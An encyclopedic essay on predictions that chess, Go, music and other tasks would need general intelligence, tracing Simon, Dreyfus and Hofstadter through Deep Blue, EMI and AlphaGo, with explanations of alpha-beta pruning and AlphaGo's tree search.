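# Narrow AI and the failed predictions that a task would require general intelligence

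## What it means to say that a task needs general intelligence

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence that performs well on one task or a small family of tasks, such as a chess engine, and has no useful ability outside it. It is usually contrasted with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do, or quickly learn, most of the cognitive tasks that people can. Since the 1950s, researchers and commentators have predicted that only a machine with general intelligence would master certain tasks, among them chess, Go, translation, driving and mathematics. Narrow programs then mastered several of these tasks. Large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and can do many different things, some of them badly, mastered others. No program has yet mastered the remaining few.

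Judging whether a prediction failed is often harder than it looks, because the answer depends on how the person worded the prediction and what else the machine that succeeded at the task could do.

### Narrow, broad and general systems

The expert systems of the 1980s were especially clear examples of narrow AI. Programmers interviewed specialists, wrote down what they knew as rules, and had a computer draw conclusions from the rules. Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, put their size at 300 to 15,000 rules and found that they worked best in small, stable areas of a subject. When a case fell outside its area, a system failed suddenly and could not recover.

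In *From So Simple a Beginning* (2022), Nigel Shadbolt uses "narrow AI" for systems that each achieve a single task and reserves "AGI" for a system "able to range across widely differing tasks and contexts". But the essay also describes GPT-3, an early large language model, as adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Such a system is best called broad, meaning that it has useful ability in many unrelated tasks, whether or not it has enough to count as generally intelligent.

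Definitions of general intelligence differ on how much ability is enough. AI researchers never agreed on what intelligence is, and Mallery reported that many leading figures refused to offer a working definition. Researchers also have different goals. Stuart Shapiro's 1990s encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* distinguished those who want a program to think as people do, including making similar mistakes, from those who will use any technique that gets the task done. "What people can do" is also ambiguous. Roman Yampolskiy's 2012 paper *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* offered two standards: everything that any human mind can do, and the average answer of all human minds. A machine that met the second standard could still fall far short of the first.

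### Three kinds of claim

A necessity claim is the claim that a system can do some task only if it has general intelligence. Shapiro made one about language, arguing that "a complete natural language system will also be a complete intelligent system" because understanding language takes encyclopedic knowledge. Douglas Hofstadter made a famous one about chess.

A transfer claim is the claim that a method that solves one task will also work on most others. IBM's Watson program beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the hope that it could go on to work as a physician was a transfer claim. But according to Shadbolt, IBM ended up with assistants for routine medical tasks.

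A timing claim is a forecast that a machine of any kind will do the task by a certain date, such as "A machine will referee a professional football match by 2040."

Someone can hold one of these claims without the others. For example, they can think that Go needs no general intelligence and still expect the method behind a Go program to be useful nearly everywhere. But people also combine the claims into an argument about timing: the task needs general intelligence, general intelligence is decades away, so the task is decades away. The argument is valid, but its conclusion is only as reliable as the premise that the task needs general intelligence. If a narrow program does the task early, the forecast fails even if the forecaster was right about how distant general intelligence is.

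A task needs general intelligence if every system that does the task has general intelligence. Only a system that does the task without general intelligence can disprove such a claim. A program that plays chess at world-champion level and can do nothing else disproves it for chess. A machine that plays equally well and can also draft a will and plan a journey is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, since a narrow program might play just as well a year later.

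Definitions of general intelligence disagree about systems that are broad but still fall well short of people. If such a system does a task that was said to need general intelligence, its success refutes the claim as literally stated on a demanding definition, but not on a looser one that counts the system as generally intelligent. It therefore seems fairest to let the claim stand until a plainly narrow system does the task. This is generous to the people who made the predictions, but it means that a claim refuted this way has failed on any reasonable definition.

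### AI-complete problems

In the 1980s researchers began to use the term "AI-complete" for tasks that they thought needed general intelligence. Mallery credited the term to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo and explained it by analogy with NP-completeness. He said that an AI-complete problem is as hard as the central problem of AI, making computers as intelligent as people. He applied the term to understanding text.

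The *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes such a problem more bluntly as "just too hard". Its two examples are seeing and using language as well as a human does. The evidence given is that all attempts so far had foundered on the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to require. The 1991 edition, which Yampolskiy quotes, has the year in brackets after "so far", and the later edition has the same sentence with the year changed to 2003. The entry therefore relies on a fairly long track record rather than a proof.

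NP-completeness does rest on proofs. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives two conditions for a problem L to be NP-complete:

1. L is itself in NP.
2. For any other problem L′ in NP, there is a polynomial-time algorithm that solves L′ with the help of an oracle for L, an imaginary device that answers any instance of L on request.

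An algorithm of that kind is a reduction of L′ to L. Computer scientists have used reductions to show that thousands of seemingly unrelated problems in physics, biology, industry and logic are equivalent in this sense, so a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all.

Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" by analogy with NP-completeness, but gave no reductions from one task to another. To justify the analogy, someone would have to show, step by step, how to turn a program with a native speaker's command of English into a program that sees, and then turn that into a program that can control a robot, with little extra work each time. Researchers instead argued in prose. Shapiro listed natural language, problem solving and search, knowledge representation and reasoning, learning, vision, and robotics as AI-complete areas, and gave a short reason for each. For instance,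 he included robotics because robots must cope with new circumstances, and so must be able to solve problems and learn. He included learning because the ultimate learning machine would acquire general intelligence.

In the argument about robots, a machine supposedly needs general intelligence before it can do its job, whereas in the argument about learning it would gain that intelligence afterwards. *What if we had oracles for common machine learning problems?*, an essay on imaginary problem-solving devices, takes the second view, describing AI-complete problems as those whose solution would let someone build a truly intelligent machine as a byproduct. This version is harder to test because, if a narrow program does the task and no general intelligence follows, a defender can always reply that nobody has yet put the program to proper use.

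Other researchers applied the label to many kinds of tasks. Yampolskiy collected published suggestions that included machine translation, working out the intended sense of an ambiguous word, common-sense planning, dreaming, and managing changes to biomedical vocabularies. He also lists foreign policy and cites Mallery for it, though the footnote where Mallery introduces the term is about understanding text. The variety of this list supports the remark on LessWrong's *AI-complete* page that people mostly use the term to convey how difficult a problem feels.

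Some researchers tried to supply the missing mathematics. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) built a model of computation that includes a human and used it to classify standard AI problems. Yampolskiy went further and claimed actual reductions. He imagined a "human oracle" that can compute whatever any human mind can, and defined an AI problem as one that this oracle can solve. An AI problem is AI-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every other AI problem into it.

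His first example is the Turing test, in which an examiner puts written questions to a hidden respondent and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Any problem a human can solve can be converted to this test by posing it as a question, with the solution as the expected answer. He then moves to question answering, since a perfect question-answerer could pass the test by replying to each of the examiner's remarks, and then to speech understanding, since text-to-speech software can turn any written question into a spoken one.

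These are reductions in form, but they establish very little. A Turing test in which the examiner may ask anything already contains every question that a person can answer, so turning a problem into "a question in the test" is trivial and shows nothing about how seeing is related to talking. Complexity theorists guard against a similar fault. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* points out that a claimed equivalence between two problems is uninformative if the machine that converts one into the other is powerful enough to solve them by itself. "AI-complete" is therefore best read as a necessity claim stated in the terms of complexity theory, and it needs the same evidence as any other necessity claim.

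### The AI effect

People tend to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, a habit known as the AI effect. Shapiro traced it to one of the oldest definitions of the field, the attempt to program computers to do what until recently only people could do. Under that definition, a problem stops being part of AI once a computer can solve it, so AI "is left with only its failures". His example is SAINT, a program by James Slagle that solved symbolic integration problems about as well as first-year calculus students. Researchers regarded it as AI at the time. By the 1990s commercial software could do far more, but many people did not regard that software as a product of AI research. Mallery had noticed the same change in how people saw AI techniques, which had an almost mystical aura in the laboratory and became ordinary tools once programmers understood them.

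Not every such change of mind comes from this habit. Suppose a teacher in 1955 believed that anyone who can integrate difficult functions must be generally clever. This was probably a decent rule for her students. Then she sees SAINT, a program that integrates and does nothing else. She should conclude that integration is poor evidence of general intelligence in a machine, because SAINT can integrate without being generally intelligent. But she has no grounds for denying that SAINT achieved anything, or for claiming that she never thought much of integration.

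Changing one's mind about whether a task needs general intelligence is justified if the machine that did it turned out to lack something, such as any ability beyond the task. It is the AI effect if the only new fact is that a machine has succeeded, or that somebody can now explain how. One test is whether the reason for the change would apply equally to a broad system. "It can do nothing else" would not. "It is only computation" would apply to any computer program, so it cannot help to distinguish a narrow system from a general one. Whether a critic has moved the goalposts usually depends on which kind of reason the critic had in mind.

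### Three verdicts and a hospital kitchen

At any given date, a necessity claim is in one of three states. It is refuted if a narrow system has done the task, met by a broad system if only broad systems have done it, and unmet if no system has done it. A claim met by a broad system still stands, but a narrow system could refute it later. An unmet claim can move to either of the other states. A refuted claim stays refuted unless someone changes the task.

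Suppose a hospital cook claims that no machine without general intelligence will ever plan the week's menus, because the job requires knowledge of nutrition, prices, religious rules and what sick people can face eating. A program might do it by storing the cost, nutrients and forbidden ingredients of 4,000 recipes and searching for the cheapest combination that satisfies every patient's restrictions. If dietitians rate its menus as highly as the cook's for a year, her claim is refuted, because the program can do nothing else. Now suppose instead that the only machine to plan menus that well is a language model that can also explain tax forms and correct computer code. Then a broad system has done the task, and the cook may still be right that it requires general intelligence.

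Suppose that the recipe program succeeds but the cook does not change her mind. She explains that planning menus always included deciding what to do when the fish fails to arrive and persuading a patient who will not eat. The programmers reply that she said "plan the week's menus" and that the menus are planned. Both readings fit her words, so both sides can claim to be right, and no further test of the program will settle the dispute.

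Real claims have the same weakness. Shapiro argued that vision is AI-complete if "we take 'interpreting' broadly enough", so his claim depends on how broadly we take it. A narrow program can interpret an image if that only means reading the letters on a printed page. But if it means understanding everything a person would understand from the scene, the task requires general intelligence by definition, and no narrow system could refute the claim. Yampolskiy made a similar distinction for question answering. He counted it as AI-complete only where a question may depend on earlier ones, and said that machines like Watson could already handle questions that stand alone. The distinction is sensible, but he made it after Watson played, which makes it less convincing as a prediction.

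The cook could have protected herself by writing down beforehand what the machine would receive, which emergencies counted as part of the job, who would judge the results and how good they had to be. This would take a morning for a kitchen, but it may be impossible for some of the tasks on the old lists. Shapiro himself observed that nobody has well-defined criteria for whether a person understands a language, and concluded that there cannot be any for programs either.

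## Chess from 1950 to 1997

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal and who has won, so nobody can dispute whether a machine did the task. In *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon gave this as one of his reasons for starting with chess. He considered the game "of no importance in itself" and hoped that work on it would produce techniques for more practical problems.

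In a more technical paper, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon wrote that a skilful chess machine would force people either to admit that mechanized thinking is possible or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'". The second reaction is the AI effect, which Shannon described before any computer had played a game of chess.

### The hopes of the 1950s

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon expected much more from chess than Shannon did. In a 1958 article on chess programs, they wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. This is a transfer claim, although "would seem" softens it a little. A 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, quoted in an Open Philanthropy study of old AI forecasts (Muehlhauser 2016), attributes the same belief to the first AI researchers as a group.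 They thought a few principles lay behind all intelligent behavior, and that they could find them in chess and use them elsewhere.

Feigenbaum and McCorduck remarked that somebody should have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and how many brilliant people play mediocre chess. This was decent but inconclusive evidence against the belief that chess requires general intelligence. An unexceptional person who plays brilliant chess can still hold a conversation, cook dinner and find the way home, so human players could never show whether chess skill can exist without those other abilities.

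Whether success at chess would reveal anything about the mind depended on how the machine chose its moves. Shannon described an experiment in which the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot asked other masters to think aloud about a position. In one typical case, the master considered 16 variations and 44 positions in total. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 32 legal moves, so a computer that checked every sequence of two moves by each side would have to consider about a million variations. It would still play poorly, because good players often see four or five moves ahead along important lines.

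A programmer could therefore try to copy the master's selectiveness or rely on the computer's speed. Newell, Shaw and Simon took the first approach with their program, NSS. The IEEE Computer Society's short biography *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts NSS's highly selective, humanlike search with later, stronger programs that used massive computing power to make up for a lack of chess knowledge. If a program like NSS had become champion, the transfer claim would have looked quite plausible.

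On November 14, 1957, Simon predicted at the banquet of an operations research meeting in Pittsburgh that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. He also predicted that within the same ten years a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. Simon and Newell published the speech as a joint paper, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958).

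In the same speech, Simon said that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. Muehlhauser points out that Simon gave no date for this. Muehlhauser also thinks that people exaggerate Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do. In context, Simon was discussing which jobs would be economical to automate, and he expected people to keep their advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. The chess forecast is easier to judge because it was about a specific task and had a deadline.

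### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

By 1965 Simon's deadline was two years away and chess programs still played badly. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pointed this out in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, and mentioned that a ten-year-old had beaten NSS. His explanation was that a good player first senses which part of the board matters and then works through particular moves, whereas a program has to work through moves from the start, and their number grows explosively.

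Dreyfus's remarks described the programs of the day, but other people later repeated them as a prediction that no computer would ever play good chess. In 1967 he lost a game to Mac Hack, a program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, to the delight of the AI researchers he had criticized. The game showed that programs had improved and that Dreyfus was not a strong player, but it gave no evidence about whether Mac Hack chose its moves the way a person does.

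Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading the 1965 report he concluded that Dreyfus had been largely right about the AI of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser also found that many later accounts misrepresent the report. Dreyfus was partly to blame, since he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with the methods of the time.

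His record on chess looks mixed. He was right that masters don't play by checking every possible line of play, but it did not follow that a machine that checked nearly all of them would stay weak.

### Hofstadter's prediction

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made the best-known claim that unbeatable chess would require general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), his book on minds, machines and self-reference, he asked, "Will there be chess programs that can beat anyone?" He answered, "No. There may be programs which can beat anyone at chess ..." He imagined inviting such a program to play and hearing that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

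Hofstadter's reason was that real intelligence depends on a "total overview capacity", or the ability to "jump out of the system". A chess player uses this ability when she stops calculating, notices that her opponent always plays too cautiously with black, and changes her whole approach. Hofstadter thought that once a program could do this, its makers could no longer contain it.

He argues that beating everyone at chess requires the ability to step back, and that a program with that ability will not stay confined to chess. A program that beat everyone without ever stepping back would disprove the first claim but not the second.

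Hofstadter presented all this as personal opinion that might change as he learned more. Elsewhere in the book he noted that people used to put a computer champion ten years away, and that ten years later it still seemed more than ten years away. He used this to illustrate Hofstadter's Law, which holds that a task always takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's Law.

Hofstadter made a similar claim about music. He thought that a program would write beautiful music one day, but not soon, because music expresses emotions and the program would need emotions as complex as ours. To compose as Bach or Chopin did, it would have to make its own way through the world and have feelings about what it found there. He allowed that programs without emotions might still produce forgeries, meaning imitations of the surface patterns of earlier music.

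### How Deep Blue chose a move

Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and their colleagues built the chess machine Deep Blue at IBM. It relied much more on speed than on humanlike selectiveness, and most of its method was already in Shannon's article.

The method uses a game tree. The current position is the root, and each legal move or reply leads to a new position. Assuming 32 legal moves per position and games of 40 moves for each side, Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120 possible games, too many for anyone to search. The program therefore looks ahead only a limited number of half-moves (moves by one player) and estimates how good the resulting positions are.

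An evaluation function makes the estimate. Shannon's version started with the usual piece values, in which a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five, and a bishop or knight about three. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop, and all else is equal, the position is worth about +2 to White. The function then added or subtracted smaller amounts for factors such as mobility, king safety and pawn structure.

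The program then works backwards from these estimates, assuming that White will always pick the move with the highest value and Black the move with the lowest. This procedure, called minimax, gives a value to every move that White can make now, and the program plays the one with the highest value.

Most of the work in minimax is unnecessary, and alpha-beta pruning skips it. Suppose the program has already found that if White plays a rook move, the worst that Black can do leaves White one pawn ahead. It then considers a knight move, and the first reply it examines leaves White two pawns behind. It can reject the knight move without examining Black's 30 or so other replies, because Black can already make it worse for White than the rook move. Alpha-beta returns the same value as a full search to the same depth. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page credits Newell and Simon with inventing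 it and names John McCarthy, Arthur Samuel and Alexander Brudno as independent inventors.

The saving is very large. Suppose there are 35 moves in every position, a common estimate that is close to Shannon's. Six half-moves then give 35^6 lines, or about 1.8 billion. To prove the value of the best move, the program has to establish two things:

1. White can get at least this much. For this, the program needs only one good move for White at each turn, but it must check every reply by Black. White and Black each have three turns in six half-moves, so this takes 35^3 = 42,875 lines.
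2. White cannot get more. Now it needs only one good reply for Black at each turn, but it must check every move by White, which takes another 42,875 lines.

One line belongs to both groups, so the total is 85,749, or about 86,000.

| Half-moves | Lines without pruning | Lines with perfect pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 69 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 2,449 |
| 6 | about 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 12 | about 3.4 × 10^18 | about 3.7 billion |

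As the table shows, perfect pruning lets a program search about twice as deep for a similar amount of work. It would require the program to examine the best move first every time, and a program that could do that would not need to search. Real programs estimate a good order, for example from a shallower search, and get part of the benefit.

IBM added special chess chips, each of which searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, according to *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999). The designers' slides for the Hot Chips conference say that Deep Blue had 30 computers with 16 chips each, or 480 in total. Together the chips could in theory have searched about a billion positions per second.

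The actual speed was much lower. The slides give an average of 200 million positions per second, an often-repeated figure, but Campbell, Hoane and Hsu reported in their 2002 paper an average of 126 million for the longer searches of the 1997 match. Part of the gap arises because alpha-beta search is hard to divide among hundreds of chips, since the positions one chip can skip depend on results from the others.

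A player in a championship game has about three minutes per move. At 126 million positions per second, Deep Blue could search roughly 23 billion positions in that time. With 35 moves per position, this is enough to search six half-moves ahead without pruning and twelve with perfect pruning. The difference is a fair estimate of how much pruning mattered, although Deep Blue searched forcing sequences more deeply than quiet ones.

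Deep Blue's designers described speed in their slides as secondary to fitting everything on one chip, including every evaluation term they could find in chess books. They also created terms to deal with the known weaknesses of chess computers, and left room for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared. So people had put a good deal of chess knowledge into Deep Blue, in the form of points to add or subtract.

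### The two matches

Deep Blue first played Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the opening game, but Kasparov won three of the other five, drew two, and took the match 4–2. IBM improved the machine, and in New York in May 1997 it beat him 3½–2½. Kasparov won the first game, Deep Blue won the second and the sixth, and they drew the other three.

After the opening game in 1996, Hofstadter told a reporter, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He still thought Kasparov was a deep thinker, but he now believed a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings. Years later he said he would not have predicted that such a boring kind of program would defeat the world champion.

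Hofstadter had good reasons to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence. He had learned that the machine's method did not use the ability he thought essential, and that the machine could only play chess. His change of mind therefore seems mostly not to have been an example of the AI effect.

In a magazine profile that Longreads excerpted, he also said that Deep Blue's good play reveals nothing about how people play chess or how Kasparov understands a chessboard. He could have made this complaint whether Deep Blue won or lost, because he wanted AI to explain the mind, while the IBM team wanted to win.

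### What Deep Blue could not do

The computer scientist Ernest Davis revisited Hofstadter's prediction in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between the two matches, when Kasparov was still the winner. Davis already considered the prediction "thoroughly disproved", since Deep Blue could beat almost anyone and a slightly better program might soon beat everyone. He was a little early, but Deep Blue's win in the second match the following year proved him right.

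Davis was more interested in how little Deep Blue could do. It could not talk about poetry, learn, or form abstractions. It could not say what checkmate is, or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. A child who has just learned the rules can do both. According to Davis, Deep Blue had no concept of strategies, gambits or forks, and all it could do was produce "a next move of extraordinary quality".

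He also wrote that the machine knew astonishingly little about chess, which is hard to reconcile with the designers' slides unless "knew" means something fairly demanding. An evaluation term could add a fraction of a pawn for a well-placed rook, but Deep Blue could use that fact only to calculate a score. A person who knows why the rook is well placed can also explain it to a pupil and recognize when the usual advice fails.

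Davis nevertheless thought that Hofstadter was "profoundly right" in a deeper sense. He read the book as mainly about the relation between working within a system and reasoning about it from outside. On this account, Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step outside the game, identify Deep Blue's weaknesses and exploit them. Even if a later program beat people who reasoned this way, Davis wrote, anyone who can abstract would still have creative and adaptive capacities "immeasurably beyond" those of a reasoner who cannot.

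The 1997 result took away Hofstadter's best piece of evidence, because Kasparov lost even though he could still step outside the game. The broader claim that abstraction is enormously useful across life as a whole is probably true, but it doesn't depend on who wins at chess. It therefore can't support Hofstadter's more specific prediction that nobody could build an unbeatable chess player without abstraction.

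A better argument for Hofstadter is that the IBM team stepped outside the system in 1997, so general intelligence was necessary and the engineers supplied it. They studied how earlier machines had lost, added evaluation terms to address those weaknesses, and could adjust the program between games. But engineers also supply intelligence to pocket calculators. By that standard, every task that any machine does requires general intelligence, and the claim no longer distinguishes chess from long division. Hofstadter was clearly writing about the program, since he expected the program itself to get bored.

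### Music and EMI

Hofstadter's claim about music was tested at about the same time. In 1996 he said that chess was "cerebral and intellectual" but lacked the emotional depth of music, and that it would be "a terrible thing" if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level. He had already tied music to emotion in 1979, so he was mostly repeating himself, though his remarks could look like a retreat from chess to music after the first game in Philadelphia.

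David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had been working since the 1980s on a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI. The program had no emotions or life experience and worked only from a collection of scores by one composer, which Cope supplied. EMI cut the scores into short fragments, classified each fragment by its role in the phrase, such as building or resolving tension, and searched for patterns that recurred in several works. It then joined fragments into a new piece, choosing each one so that its role fitted what came before, and kept some of the recurring patterns to make the piece sound like that composer.

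In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard three pieces in the style of Bach: one by Bach, one by the music theorist Steve Larson, and one by the computer program EMI. The listeners thought EMI's piece was the real Bach and Larson's was the computer's.

Hofstadter lectured about EMI and wrote a long essay for Cope's 2001 book *Virtual Music*, in which he admitted that the program's pieces troubled him. He worried that Chopin, music in general, or perhaps the human mind might be shallower than he had always believed. He also pointed out that EMI depended on the works of the composers it imitated.

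Whether the music claim has been refuted depends on what counts as writing beautiful music. If it means writing pieces that a concert audience takes for Bach's, then a narrow program has done it without feeling anything. But Hofstadter had made an exception for forgeries, and EMI's pieces were imitations by design, so someone who holds to the original wording can say that EMI produced what he allowed for. However, the 1979 text gives no way to tell an excellent forgery from the real thing, apart from knowing who wrote it. The Oregon audience did not know who had written which piece, and guessed wrong.

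EMI seems to have refuted the claim about what listeners can hear, but not to have tested the claim about creating a new style, as Bach and Chopin did. Hofstadter's unease suggests he had expected forgeries to be much easier to spot.

### How the chess claims fared

Simon was right that a computer would eventually beat the best chess players, but his forecast that this would happen within ten years failed, as it took almost forty. In 1967, at his deadline, Mac Hack could beat Dreyfus but was much weaker than the best players.

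Chess programs have refuted Hofstadter's claim that a program would need general intelligence to "beat anyone" at chess. Deep Blue's win in 1997 left reasonable doubt, because it beat one opponent by a single point over six games and IBM then retired it without a rematch. Later programs, including AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, removed that doubt by becoming far stronger than any person.

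The transfer claim of Newell, Shaw and Simon also failed, although it is easier to defend. Deep Blue, the leading example of a successful chess machine, revealed very little about human thought. Its chips could only play chess, and its evaluation terms would have been meaningless even in checkers. Defenders can point out that the three men expected a successful machine to choose its moves roughly as people do, and Deep Blue did not. But they wrote about a successful chess machine without specifying how it had to succeed.

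In a way, Simon and Hofstadter made the same mistake in believing that a champion program would have to think somewhat like a person. Simon thought programmers would soon manage this, so he expected a champion by 1967. Hofstadter thought it would take a complete mind, so he expected no champion that could only play chess. Their shared belief proved false, which left little support for either forecast, though Simon's was far too optimistic and Hofstadter's too pessimistic.

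Shannon's more modest hope held up better, since game-tree search and alpha-beta pruning were useful in other two-player games, as long as the tree did not branch too much and a program could estimate who was ahead. McCarthy wrote, in a passage quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, that chess programs capture some human chess abilities but rely on the limited effective branching of the tree. In a game with several times as many legal moves per turn, the same method could not search nearly as far ahead.

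## Go from 1997 to the defeats of superhuman programs

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the empty points of a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, Go replaced chess as the standard example of a game that computers could not master.

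### Why Go seemed harder than chess

Go offers far more moves than chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives rough averages of 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and 250 and 150 for Go. These figures imply more than 10^123 possible games of chess and more than 10^359 of Go.

No computer could search the full game tree of chess or Go, so a more useful comparison is how far ahead a program could look. A search as large as Deep Blue's covers six to twelve half-moves of chess, depending on how well pruning works, but only four to eight of Go.

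Searching eight half-moves deep might still have been enough if a program could then tell who was ahead. Counting the pieces gives a decent first estimate in chess, but in Go all stones are alike, and a large group may be an asset or a liability depending on whether the opponent can eventually capture it. That may not become clear for dozens of moves. Good players can often judge such a group at a glance, but they struggle to explain how, so programmers had no rules to copy.

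### The forecasts of 1997 and after

Two months after Deep Blue's victory, George Johnson wrote in The New York Times about why people would long remain the champions at Go. He quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, who said that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" and that it could take even longer. Hut also said that a reasonably intelligent person could beat every existing program after learning the game for a few months. Johnson revisited the article in 2016, in a piece that Deccan Herald reprinted.

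Hut's forecast was about timing. His evidence showed how bad the programs of 1997 were but gave little indication of how quickly they would improve.

Johnson wrote that to play even a decent game, a computer would need to recognize subtle patterns and draw on "the kind of intuitive knowledge that is the hallmark of human intelligence." This is weaker than a claim that Go needs general intelligence, because a program might have that sort of intuition only about Go. But Johnson also wrote that a program's defeat of a human champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing," so he apparently expected the winning program to be able to do more than play Go.

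In 2002 ChessBase's *Forget chess* quoted David Fotland, who sold one of the few commercial Go programs, as saying that a strong Go program would teach programmers more about humanlike thinking than a strong chess program would. ChessBase itself thought it far more likely that somebody would find a brute-force solution first, as had happened in chess.

A columnist had predicted that a program would beat the world champion in 2035, and explained why in HuffPost's *The Games Computers Play*. The columnist argued that expert players understand things they cannot explain or quantify, and asked how programmers could make rapid progress if they could not extract this knowledge.

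### How AlphaGo chose a move

By 2015 the best Go programs had reached strong amateur level with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that Rémi Coulom named in 2006. Such a program judges an unfinished game by playing it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves and counting each side's wins, so it doesn't need a formula for evaluating the position. Each of these simulated games is called a rollout. If Black wins 60 of 100 rollouts from a position, the program estimates Black's chances at 60%. The program also builds a search tree as it goes, and runs more rollouts for the moves that have done well so far.

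DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, added neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes on examples. AlphaGo used two main kinds. A policy network takes a board position and gives a probability for each legal move, and a value network takes a position and estimates who will win. According to Silver and colleagues, DeepMind trained them in three stages:

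1. It trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, adjusting it to predict the move that the human expert had made. On new positions the network predicted correctly 57.0% of the time, while the best earlier system managed 44.4%. DeepMind also trained a cruder version for rollouts, which was right only 24.2% of the time but took 2 millionths of a second per move instead of 3 thousandths.
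2. It made a copy of the policy network and had it play against its own earlier versions. After each game, the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. The copy came to beat the original in more than 80% of games.
3. It had this stronger network play millions of games against itself, took one position from each of 30 million games, and trained the value network to predict the winner. DeepMind had first tried using every position from human games, but neighboring positions differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorized results instead of learning to judge positions.

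During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search. For each move *a* in a position *s*, the program stored three numbers: the prior probability P(s, a) from the policy network, the number of times N(s, a) that the search had already tried the move, and the average result Q(s, a) of those tries, where +1 is a win and −1 is a loss. At each step down the tree it picked the move with the highest value of

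Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

The first term favors moves that have led to good results so far in the search. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried, and a move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it.

Suppose there are three legal moves and the constant of proportionality is 1. After eleven tries the numbers might be:

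| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The program tries move A again because A has the highest total, and follows the tree down to a position it has not yet evaluated. The value network gives that position −0.2, and a rollout from it ends in a loss, which counts as −1. AlphaGo played best when it weighted the two equally, so the program averages them to get −0.6. The average for A falls to (9 × 0.10 − 0.6) / 10 = 0.03, its bonus falls to about 0.05, and its total is now about 0.08, so the program tries B next. After thousands of tries, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

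The search worked better with the first policy network, which imitated people, than with the stronger one from the second stage. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas the stronger network concentrated on a single best move. The stronger network's games were more useful for training the value network.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs and beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in Seoul. In the second game it played a move so unusual that commentators at first took it for a mistake (Google DeepMind, 2026), but about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place.

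### What became of the forecasts

AlphaGo's win came nineteen years after Hut predicted it would take a hundred. "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction," he told Johnson. The win also proved the 2035 forecast wrong. Its author blamed a failure to foresee that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, would take an interest in Go. But the more basic flaw in the forecast's argument was the assumption that a program could only acquire an expert's knowledge if the expert explained it. AlphaGo's networks learned from experts' moves without any explanation.

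Johnson had been right that a Go program would need to recognize subtle patterns. The policy network from the second stage, which chose its moves without looking ahead, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. AlphaGo had something like intuition, if intuition means judging a position at a glance, without reasons anyone can state. ChessBase was mostly wrong, because speed alone was not enough to win at Go, although one version of AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors.

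The idea that a machine with this kind of intuition would be close to human intelligence in general turned out to be wrong. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, told Johnson that AlphaGo could recognize only patterns on Go boards, could not generalize even to similar games with different rules, and needed millions of examples where a person seems to need a few. A narrow system had therefore beaten a champion, which refuted any claim that doing so requires general intelligence.

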